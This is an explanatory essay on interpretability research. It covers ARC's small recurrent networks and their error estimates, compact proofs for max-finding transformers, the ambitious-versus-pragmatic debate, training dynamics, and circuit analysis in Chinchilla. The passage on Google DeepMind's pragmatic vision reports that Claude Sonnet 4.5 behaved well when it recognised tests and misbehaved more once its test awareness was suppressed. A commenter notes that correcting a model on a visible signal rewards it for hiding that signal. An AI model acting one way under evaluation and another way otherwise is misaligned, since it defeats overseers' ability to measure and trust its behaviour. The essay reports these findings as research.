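The networks that ARC has studied longest are recurrent neural networks. They read a list one number at a time, using the same weights at every step, and their neurons carry information from each step to the next. The smallest version discussed here has two neurons and finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one.

After analysing the trained version, ARC wrote down a handmade version that is always right. Call its neurons P and Q. Both start at 0, and when the network reads a number x, they change to:

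new P = ReLU(x − P + Q)

new Q = ReLU(−x + P − Q)

At the end, the first position gets the score P − Q and the second position gets Q − P. For the inputs (1, 3), the first step gives P = 1 and Q = ReLU(−1) = 0. The second step gives P = ReLU(3 − 1 + 0) = 2 and Q = ReLU(−3 + 1 − 0) = 0.

| Inputs | P and Q after the first number | P and Q after the second | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | First position |
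| (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Second position |

Both answers point to the 1. The method works for any two numbers because, after the first step, P − Q equals the first number, even if that number is negative. The second step subtracts the first number from the second, and the sign of the result shows which is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights, and makes about one mistake in 13,000. To explain this, ARC looked at the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive when the first number is larger. Since the network contains only additions, multiplications by fixed weights and ReLUs, the possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each region this difference has the form:

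difference = a₀ × first number − a₁ × second number

In the handmade network, a₀ and a₁ are both 2 everywhere. In the trained network, they are positive but vary from region to region. Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line where the two inputs are equal, so there it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two regions contain that line, so a₀ and a₁ must be almost equal there, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore go wrong only when its two inputs are very close together. The calculated error rate is about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate.

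The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four simpler regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, because a match to one part in 2¹¹ costs 11 bits each time

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation, since training probably had to make those numbers almost equal. The estimate took a few calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to detect such a rare mistake.

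### Symmetry at 32 parameters

ARC explained the first network by checking every region, but this quickly becomes impractical. Each neuron's ReLU is either on or off at each step, so the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 16 neurons and ten steps there are 2¹⁶⁰ patterns (a 49-digit number), although many of them can never occur. With even one bit of surprise per region, an explanation's total surprise would soon far exceed the information in the weights.

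The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC already considered checking all the network's regions inadequate as an explanation, so its researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The handmade two-neuron network shows how this can work. If both inputs change sign, P and Q swap values, and so do the two scores. The result for (1, 3) therefore also gives the result for (−1, −3), and half of the regions need no separate check.

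In a trained network such symmetries hold only roughly, so treating them as exact adds error. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the first one. The analysis also led to a handmade version of the network that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

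### Where the analysis stops

For the network with 432 parameters, ARC changed its approach and looked for features and circuits, as most interpretability researchers would. It found a good one. Neurons 2 and 4 get almost no input from the other 14, and with their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow a simple rule. Neurons 6 and 7 depend almost entirely on these two and on the latest number x:

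new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

If the list begins 4, 7, 1, the neurons take these values:

| Number just read | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

N2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and N4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far (or 0, if every number has been negative). In the last row, N7 is 7 − 1, the gap between the largest number and the latest. N6 is 4 − 1, the same gap with the 7 left out. N1 builds on these four neurons and leaves out the number before the 7.

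Taking the maximum with one number left out is useful for this task. The result differs from the ordinary maximum only if the omitted number is the largest, and then it equals the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

Five of the 16 neurons form a block that is nearly separate from the rest, and each of the five has a clear meaning. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC has not explained them. The handmade network doesn't explain them either, because it has 22 neurons and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them. The handmade curve detector was good evidence because it behaved much like the original. This handmade network performs the same task better than the trained network, which shows that its method works but not whether the trained network uses it.

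The rounded weights cause another problem. Suppose a weight that ARC treats as 1 is really 1.02, and a neuron multiplies its stored maximum of 5 by that weight at every step. After nine steps, the stored value will be almost 6. ARC's analysis ignores errors like this, which matter more for neurons that build on other neurons. An estimate of the network's accuracy would have to include these errors, because they presumably cause the network's mistakes.

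The account of the five neurons would count as successful circuit analysis by ordinary standards, but it fails ARC's standard because nobody can derive the 95.3 per cent figure from it. Although the network's weights would fit on one page, the account does not explain how the parts combine to produce that figure.

### What proofs of accuracy cost

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set an even stricter test and had the same problem with errors. They wanted short proofs of a minimum accuracy, like those Wu and colleagues later produced for the networks that combine shuffles. ARC supported the work.

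Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no ordinary neurons, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average, and their mechanism is easy to describe. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. For the list 9, 12, 10, 11, the 12 gets about 71 per cent of the attention and the 11 about 21 per cent, so the network answers 12.

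The surest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but no insight. Shorter proofs use what the researchers learned about the mechanism. For example, a head's output is a weighted average, so they could prove that a network is right on every list if it is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

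| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the account of the mechanism in detail | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the network made the proofs shorter and improved the guarantee for a given length. A version of the last proof that ignored how little some parts of the network vary was equally long but guaranteed only 34.9 per cent. The guarantee also tended to be higher when the researchers' simplified picture of attention fitted a network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations obtained by other methods.

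Still, the best short proof guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy for networks that are almost always right. A proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. If 100 small errors could each push a score up or down by 1, the worst case is a shift of 100, although errors with random signs would typically shift it by about 10. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified each table of weights separately, the worst case for the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors largely cancel out.

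ARC concluded from this work that proofs are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, in which researchers assume that the unexplained parts have no structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. When ARC applied the idea to one of the networks that find the largest number, the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had. But such an estimate can be wrong if there is structure that nobody noticed. For instance, it might miss a harmful mechanism that someone had deliberately hidden, which a valid proof could not miss.

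The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The transformers that find the largest number have about 8,300 parameters each, almost 20 times as many as the network that ARC has not yet explained. They are easier to explain because attention suits their task and one simple rule covers most of what they do.

### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC invited others to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, the method also has to work on average across versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

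One of the readers who posted results in the comments on *AlgZoo* described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses only the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the signals those neurons receive from the network's previous state. This fits ARC's analysis of three of the four neurons, since the maximum of a list with one number left out is always the list's largest or second-largest number.

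Another reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. When he set every number in a list to zero except the two largest, the network was always right. Removing almost any single neuron badly reduced its accuracy, so the block of five does not perform the task alone. In his account, the activations move along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller signal records whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

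Someone replied in the thread that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked whether he could turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing the correlations from the weights, and so far he had only observed them. He then found that the pattern of active neurons becomes quite stable after a large input. While the pattern stays fixed, one can ignore the ReLUs and combine several steps into one linear calculation. Keane was not sure that this was what ARC had asked for.

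No one appears to have published a solution by late September 2026. ARC has since reported progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than sampling gives for wide networks with random weights, without running the networks. ARC compares this to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. But random weights are easier for a method that assumes no structure because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes, they contain no structure that needs to be pointed out. The difficulty with the 432-parameter network comes entirely from the structure that training produced.

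### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

ARC released the networks during a debate about whether interpretability should aim for a full understanding of how networks work (ambitious interpretability) or for whatever understanding helps with a particular problem (pragmatic interpretability). ARC thinks the ambitious side has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers a full understanding of these networks "practically a prerequisite" for the ambitious aim.

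This is more convincing as a claim about methods than about mechanisms. A language model may find the second-largest number differently from the small network, much as Llama adds hours in its own way, so explaining the small network need not explain the large one. But a method that is supposed to explain any network ought to work on one with 16 neurons. However, the small network may be hard to explain partly because it has so few neurons. ARC's handmade version used 22 to keep its features separate, while the trained one has only 16. A larger network with more neurons than it needs could be easier to understand for its size, as the weight-sparse models are, although it would also do far more things.

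ARC also doesn't require that a person understand the explanation. According to *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it to make estimates. Someone who hopes to learn how a network works by reading about its circuits would gain little from such an explanation.

About eight weeks before AlgZoo, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took the opposite course, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Its reasons included superposition, self-repair, and the errors that sparse autoencoders still make. The team also pointed out that a modern model's behaviour depends on long conversations and the tools it uses, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated. The team now chooses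 a concrete task on current models that should indicate progress towards a larger goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which measured a rate of misaligned behaviour of zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this simple method.

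The example shows that partial understanding can expose a misleading test result. It is weaker evidence that the true rate is 8 per cent, because subtracting a direction from the activations may also change other things. Google DeepMind names such side effects as a core difficulty, and a better understanding of the model would help to rule them out.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

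Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He would start with weaker measures and tighten them as the techniques improve. He hopes for a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, that people can fully read, and thinks studying it would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2. His plan depends on lessons from small models carrying over to larger ones, though he expects those lessons to be mostly about how to build readable models. ARC's results suggest that even the early steps may be slow.

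A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that heuristic arguments would be good enough, but self-repair and attention heads that work against each other had made this look hard in practice. Another commenter argued that the pragmatic approach also has a limit, because developers who use a simple signal of bad behaviour to correct a model also reward it for hiding that signal. This commenter suggested that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

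The two sides disagree mainly about how much reverse-engineering to do. Google DeepMind calls it one bet among several and does not want it to stop. Others have continued it on language models without waiting for the tiny networks to be explained. In April 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which describes a method for splitting a language model's weights into simple pieces. The model has to keep working when many of the pieces are removed, even if an adversary chooses the removals to do as much damage as possible. This resembles the worst-case reasoning of Gross and colleagues, but it tests only selected removals and does not prove that the model would keep working under the others. The researchers present the pieces as a basis for further analysis, and they still have to explain how the pieces work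 together.

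## Studying networks as they develop in training

Training starts from random weights, so whatever makes a finished network hard to explain must form during training. Some researchers study how it forms, hoping that networks are simpler early on. They compare this work to embryology and child psychology, which explain features of an adult by tracing them to an earlier stage.

### Early stages and small adults

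A "simpler stage" of a large language model can mean an early checkpoint, which is a copy of the network's weights saved partway through training. It can also mean a smaller, fully trained network, on the assumption that it resembles a large network early in training.

Only early checkpoints really fit the analogy of a child growing into an adult, because training keeps adjusting the same weights until the network is finished. A model with 70 million parameters never becomes one with 12 billion, however long it trains. Using the small model to explain the large one is more like studying adult mice to understand horses. That often works for animals because they share ancestors, but separately trained networks have no common ancestor.

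Early checkpoints have as many parameters as the finished network, so they are simpler only if they have not yet developed much structure. They may also contain structures that disappear later in training.

### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) provide the best theoretical support for the analogy in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied deep linear networks, which have more than one layer of weights but no ReLU or other activation function. Their network takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. One table of weights turns the item into hidden activations, and a second table turns those into predictions.

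Saxe and colleagues break the training data down into patterns, each of which links some items with some properties. A pattern's strength, s, measures how much of the data the pattern accounts for. In their example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the difference between the canary and the salmon because it involves all four items.

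If the weights start very small, each training step is small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern independently of the others. One can then follow a single pattern as if the network had just one weight in each layer, w₁ and w₂. Their product, a = w₁w₂, is how much of the pattern the network has learned, and learning is complete when a = s. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight:

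τ · dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ · dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

Here τ (tau) sets the time scale. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the product grows like this:

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a makes learning slow at first, because a product near zero hardly grows. The factor s − a stops the growth once the network has learned the pattern. In between, growth is roughly exponential at a rate of 2s/τ, so a strong pattern gets off the ground sooner. Starting from a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

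a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ))

Suppose two patterns have strengths s = 3 and s = 1, with a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. A single-layer network follows the equation τ · db/dt = s − b. This equation has no factor like a, so the network learns both patterns at the same relative speed.

| Time | Strong pattern learned, two layers | Weak pattern learned, two layers | Either pattern learned, one layer |
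|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At time 2, the two-layer network has almost finished learning the strong pattern and has barely started on the weak one. The steps look more sudden when the starting weights are smaller. The strong pattern takes 0.73 units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent, whatever the value of a₀, but making a₀ a thousand times smaller lengthens the wait before that rise from about 1 unit to about 2.1.

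Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and they sometimes believe things nobody could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. The two-layer network makes similar mistakes. Partway through training, it predicts that a salmon can fly because it has learned that salmon and canaries are both animals, but not yet how the two differ. Someone who treated this checkpoint as a simple version of the finished network would wrongly conclude that the finished network makes the same prediction.

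### What linearity leaves out

In this theory, small networks do resemble early stages of large ones. The number of hidden neurons limits how many patterns a network can learn. With only one hidden neuron, the network in the example would learn the strong pattern but not the weak one. Once fully trained, it would make nearly the same predictions as the larger network does at time 2.

The theory also implies which findings should carry over between networks of the same size. The data determine the order in which the network learns patterns, but determine the hidden activations only up to a rotation. Two networks with different starting weights would therefore learn the same patterns at about the same times but spread them over their neurons in different mixtures.

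However, a linear network is a very limited model of a real one. A single table of weights can compute anything that a linear network with several layers can. A linear network cannot take an absolute value or multiply two inputs, and it gains nothing from superposition. The patterns it learns also do not depend on one another, whereas an induction head is useless until a previous-token head has formed. In a real network, something could appear late because it is rare in the data or because it needs other parts first, and the theory covers only the first reason.

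Saxe and colleagues compared their results with an earlier simulation of a non-linear network that learned about plants and animals. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. This is good evidence that the order of learning does not depend on linearity, at least in a small network with neatly arranged data.

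### When heads appear and where they appear

The previous-token heads that Trott studied fit the theory's forecast that timing should be regular while location varies. They appeared near step 1,000 in all four sizes of Pythia, and a single curve for all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention over training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two training runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random starting values.

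The match in timing is rougher than these correlations suggest. Trott used 16 checkpoints, only four from after step 1,000. The two nearest to the change were at steps 512 and 1,000, so a timing difference of less than a factor of two would be hard to see. The models also had the same training text, so the data may have set the timing, as in the linear theory.

Of the five senses in which, according to Trott, two components can be "the same", these results cover two:

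| Sense | Two components match if they | Result for the previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Not tested |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training | Close match |
| Positional | sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Weak match |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | Not tested |
| Configurational | occupy the same region of weight-space | Not tested |

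He considers only a functional match necessary for saying that two components do the same thing, but thinks a match in another sense should raise our confidence. This seems right, but a developmental match is weak evidence when many things form at the same time. Several kinds of head appear between about two and ten billion tokens of training, so two heads that form at the same point could easily have different functions.

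### The same method with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested the function of circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the signals everywhere else with signals from a misleading input.

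They looked most closely at a task researchers had already studied in GPT-2, completing the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. The circuit works in three steps. First, some heads, including induction heads, detect that a name has occurred twice. A second group passes this information on. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

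Individual heads changed roles during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started to act as a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. For another task, a head that had supplied the next item in a sequence lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head six layers later became better at it. Labels given to the heads at ten billion tokens would therefore have been partly wrong for the finished model.

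The method changed much less. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit relied on the expected heads, compared with all the heads that could have contributed. Once the circuit had formed, the figures stayed fairly stable, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The three steps also appeared in all the models that could do the task, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. So for this task, an early checkpoint or a smaller model would have been a good guide to the method, but not to which head carries out which step.

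The 160-million-parameter model did not use one kind of head that other models used to detect repeated names, and the smallest model never learned the task. Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found the same for the ability to tell who is doing what in a sentence. When layers were ablated one at a time, about two layers accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect in a model with 0.4 million parameters, compared with about 21 in one with 355 million. But the larger model has 12 times as many layers, so the share of layers involved fell from 58 to 44 per cent.

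Larger models did not always learn faster. On the task with Mary and John, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the quickest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often they occur in the training text, which resembles the role of strength in the linear theory. If so, a larger network cannot learn a skill much earlier, because it must first train on enough examples.

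All of this evidence comes from one family of models and from tasks that small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues warn that models may solve harder tasks in a greater variety of ways. Models with other designs may also differ. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks how attention circuits form in three models with about a billion parameters each. According to its companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training in all three, but the models used different mechanisms from one another for more complex tasks. If this is also true of the largest models, similar timing in early training would not show that the finished models work alike, and researchers would have to search for circuits in each model separately.

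### Models with the same loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared the behaviour of models over a much wider range of sizes, using checkpoints of six OPT models from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. They measured each model's average loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

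Models with the same perplexity behaved similarly whatever their size. A large model early in training and a small one that reached the same perplexity later made similar predictions for individual tokens, and did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks with two worked examples in the prompt. If a small model had finished learning a token, usually a preposition, article or punctuation mark, the larger models had finished learning it too.

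Xia and colleagues looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. They first tried text with words replaced by random ones, and then wrong answers to test questions, but the larger models predicted both better. They then generated text by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the smallest model's. The result was grammatical but made little sense, with one narrator waking her husband and finding that she herself was still asleep.

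All the models got better at predicting such text early in training. The larger ones later got worse at it, but the smallest never reached that point. This is the most direct evidence that a small trained model can resemble a large one early in training, because the small model stopped at a stage that the large models passed through. But perplexity was a less reliable guide to how well the models predicted this text, so even models with the same overall loss were not identical.

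The main limitation for interpretability is that Xia and colleagues studied what the models predicted, not how they predicted it. The Clock and Pizza networks both added perfectly but used different methods, and two language models with the same perplexity could also use different methods. The comparison also covers only the perplexities that the small model reaches, so it leaves out whatever the large model learns afterwards, including the abilities that people say appear suddenly with size. The OPT models also had similar training and the same data, but *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to other families and, as its title says, again finds similar phases of behaviour.

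### A stage that a small network skipped

In at least one experiment, a small network went through different stages from a large one. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained two models on patterns such as ABA and ABB, in which the last item repeats the first or the second. One model had 12 layers and 85.9 million parameters, and the other had two layers and 0.53 million. A model can solve this task either with a symbolic mechanism, which tracks which items match regardless of what they are, or by relying on statistical regularities in the particular items.

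The large model first found a statistical solution. When its accuracy levelled off, it scored 0 per cent on a test for the symbolic mechanism, and its score rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. The small model went straight to the symbolic mechanism. It took longer to solve the task, but by the time it did, it already scored 96 per cent on the test.

Studying the small network here would give a fair idea of the large one's final state but a poor idea of how it developed. Possibly the large model had enough capacity to learn many particular cases, while the small one had to find a rule. The result also depended on vocabulary size, which was 50 symbols for these models. With 500 or more, the symbolic score and the accuracy rose together. In the linear theory, limited capacity stops a small network at an early stage of the large one's development, whereas in this experiment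 it may have made the small network skip that stage.

### The body plan of a small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) took the comparison with embryos further than most researchers have. They wanted to see how a model's organisation develops without first deciding which circuits to look for. Their model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no ordinary neurons.

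Their method uses many small random changes to the weights of one head at a time. If the changes that make the model worse overall also tend to make a token less likely in its context, the head normally helps to predict that token. If they tend to make the token more likely, the head normally hinders that prediction. Doing this for all 16 heads gives 16 numbers for each token in context. Wang and colleagues compare the tokens to cells and the 16 numbers to the activity of 16 genes. They plot the tokens with UMAP, a program that biologists use to place cells with similar gene activity close together.

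The plot, called a rainbow serpent, is long and thin. Tokens that the heads generally promote lie at one end, and tokens they generally suppress lie at the other. This direction accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation early in training and 95 per cent at the end. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent gets thicker as tokens in repeated text separate from the rest. Earlier studies of the same model had found that its induction heads form at around this time, so the method detected a change that was already known.

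It also revealed a new structure, which the researchers call a spacing fin. Space characters that follow other spaces moved away from the rest, with longer runs of spaces further out. This suggests that the model distinguishes spaces by how many come before them. Wang and colleagues cannot explain how it does so, and no small set of heads seems to be responsible. A researcher who looked only for small circuits might have missed the fin. It may also be prominent because of how this model splits text into tokens.

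In four training runs with different starting values, the plots had much the same layout, although different heads performed induction. In Pythia too, the overall organisation was more regular than the roles of particular heads. The researchers call the shared layout a universal body plan and suggest that the design and the data together produce it. In animals, inherited genes produce the body plan, so the analogy is a good description of the regularity but doesn't explain its cause.

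The embryo analogy can also make the plot seem more reliable than it is. Unlike a real embryo's, the network's back and belly exist only in the plot, and UMAP can distort distances. Wang and colleagues therefore rely only on large features that they could check in other ways, and they say that whether the method is useful for larger models is an open question. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M and reports groups of tokens for hundreds of patterns, from the starts of sentences to mathematical notation. It says that the structure persists across model sizes, but Pythia-14M is more than ten thousand times smaller than GPT-3.

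### Does an explanation need a history?

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers can easily misread a finished network if they ignore its history. The title refers to the time before Darwin, when people explained the traits of animals without asking how they had come about. For example, Europeans once believed that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapts a famous remark about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

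Saphra describes several ways a network's training history could correct a mistaken explanation. A feature might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the network needed it early in training but no longer does. One structure might have to exist before another can form. Two structures might compete, or a structure might be a side effect of training that was never useful.

Ablation can show that a feature no longer matters, but The Gradient essay points out that ablation puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, so the result may be an artefact of that state. Ablating a finished network also cannot show what a structure once made possible, so it could not settle whether induction heads help function-vector heads to form.

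There is some evidence that structures form before the abilities that use them. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which Saphra co-wrote, studied models that learn to fill in missing words. Attention between grammatically related words appeared in one abrupt stage, and grammatical ability followed in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, mentions a similar case, where attention circuits for recalling facts formed while factual performance was flat, shortly before it improved. These sequences suggest what an ability depends on, though something else could have caused both steps.

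*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed features through the training of two Pythia models and found an early "scaffold" that the models still seem to rely on. It studied only two model sizes and does not establish how the scaffold forms. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, saw some heads stop performing their functions during training. Together, these findings show that a structure's importance can't be judged from its age.

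Saphra accepts that researchers can establish simple facts about a finished network without studying how it developed, just as people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin. The handmade curve detector supports this, because building a working copy did not require knowing how the original formed. She also says that causal claims require experiments, not just observation of training. She recommends that researchers who analyse a finished model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. This takes little extra work when the checkpoints are public, but most commercial models' checkpoints are not.

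It is less clear whether development falls into distinct stages that researchers could study one at a time. Much of the research in this area looks for phase transitions, which are sudden changes in how a network works. *Announcing Timaeus*, the launch post of Wang and colleagues' research group, says the strongest criticism the group knows of is that nobody has established how common these transitions are. One commenter doubted that anyone had clearly shown one outside toy models, arguing that an S-shaped curve is not enough evidence. In the deep linear network, for example, the steps look sudden from a distance but follow a smooth equation throughout.

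Xia and colleagues found no phase changes in any of the behaviours they examined. Their analysis of individual tokens mostly starts after a tenth of training, or about 30 billion tokens, so it would have missed induction heads forming, which Olsson and colleagues saw before five billion tokens. The sudden improvements known as grokking are well documented in small networks, but those networks train on the same few examples thousands of times, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that no study has shown that the quantitative findings carry over directly to large-scale training. If most changes in large models are gradual, researchers can still follow them from one checkpoint to the next, but they will have no natural point at which to call a stage complete.

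## Behaviours that small models do not show

Small networks can copy text, add numbers and complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so researchers can compare how small and large models do these tasks. They can't make this comparison for a task the small network can't do, because a model that answers at random has no mechanism for finding the answer.

How much this limits small-scale research depends on how many abilities only large models have, and on whether small models can acquire them later. Both are hard to establish. Some abilities that seemed to need a huge model later appeared in much smaller ones, and some apparent jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

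### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

By 2023, researchers had explained circuits in two-layer language models and in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They chose the task of answering multiple-choice questions by letter because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do it.

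The questions came from MMLU, a test of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The researchers scored three models by whether they preferred the letter of the correct option, and again by whether they preferred its text:

| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
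| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model had some of the knowledge, since it beat guessing when scored on the text of the answers, but it could not pick the letter that went with the right answer. To confirm this, the researchers wrote questions that required no knowledge, such as which of four options was identical to the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model did better than guessing. The smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they knew to answer with a letter but did not favour the correct one.

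### Finding the heads that choose the letter

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons, which makes 5,200 parts. The researchers looked first for parts that directly raise the score of the correct letter. They calculated each part's direct effect on each letter's score, then subtracted the average, since a part that raises all four letters equally does not help to choose between them:

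net effect = contribution to the correct letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D

If B is the correct answer, and a head adds 2 to B's score and 0.4 to each of the other three, the average increase is 0.8 and the head's net effect is 2 minus 0.8, or 1.2. Over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 blocks of neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect.

The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. For example, if the correct answer was B for one question and D for another, they could run the model on the second question, insert activations from the first, and see whether the model answered B. When they inserted the activations of all 45 parts together, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the first question.

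Lieberum and colleagues found less clear results for single parts of the model. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They suspected that later parts of the model might weaken scores that are too strong, and warned that backup behaviour like self-repair could distort such tests.

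The researchers then examined where the 32 heads attend. Some always attend to the same letter, whichever answer is correct, and others spread their attention evenly over all four letters. The heads they call "correct letter heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copy that letter.

The correct letter heads seem to get information about which option is correct from other heads, called content gatherers, which attend to the text of the correct option and bring information about it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries. Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for this step, and they did not study how Chinchilla works out which answer is right, so they explained only the last part of the process.

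### When the labels change

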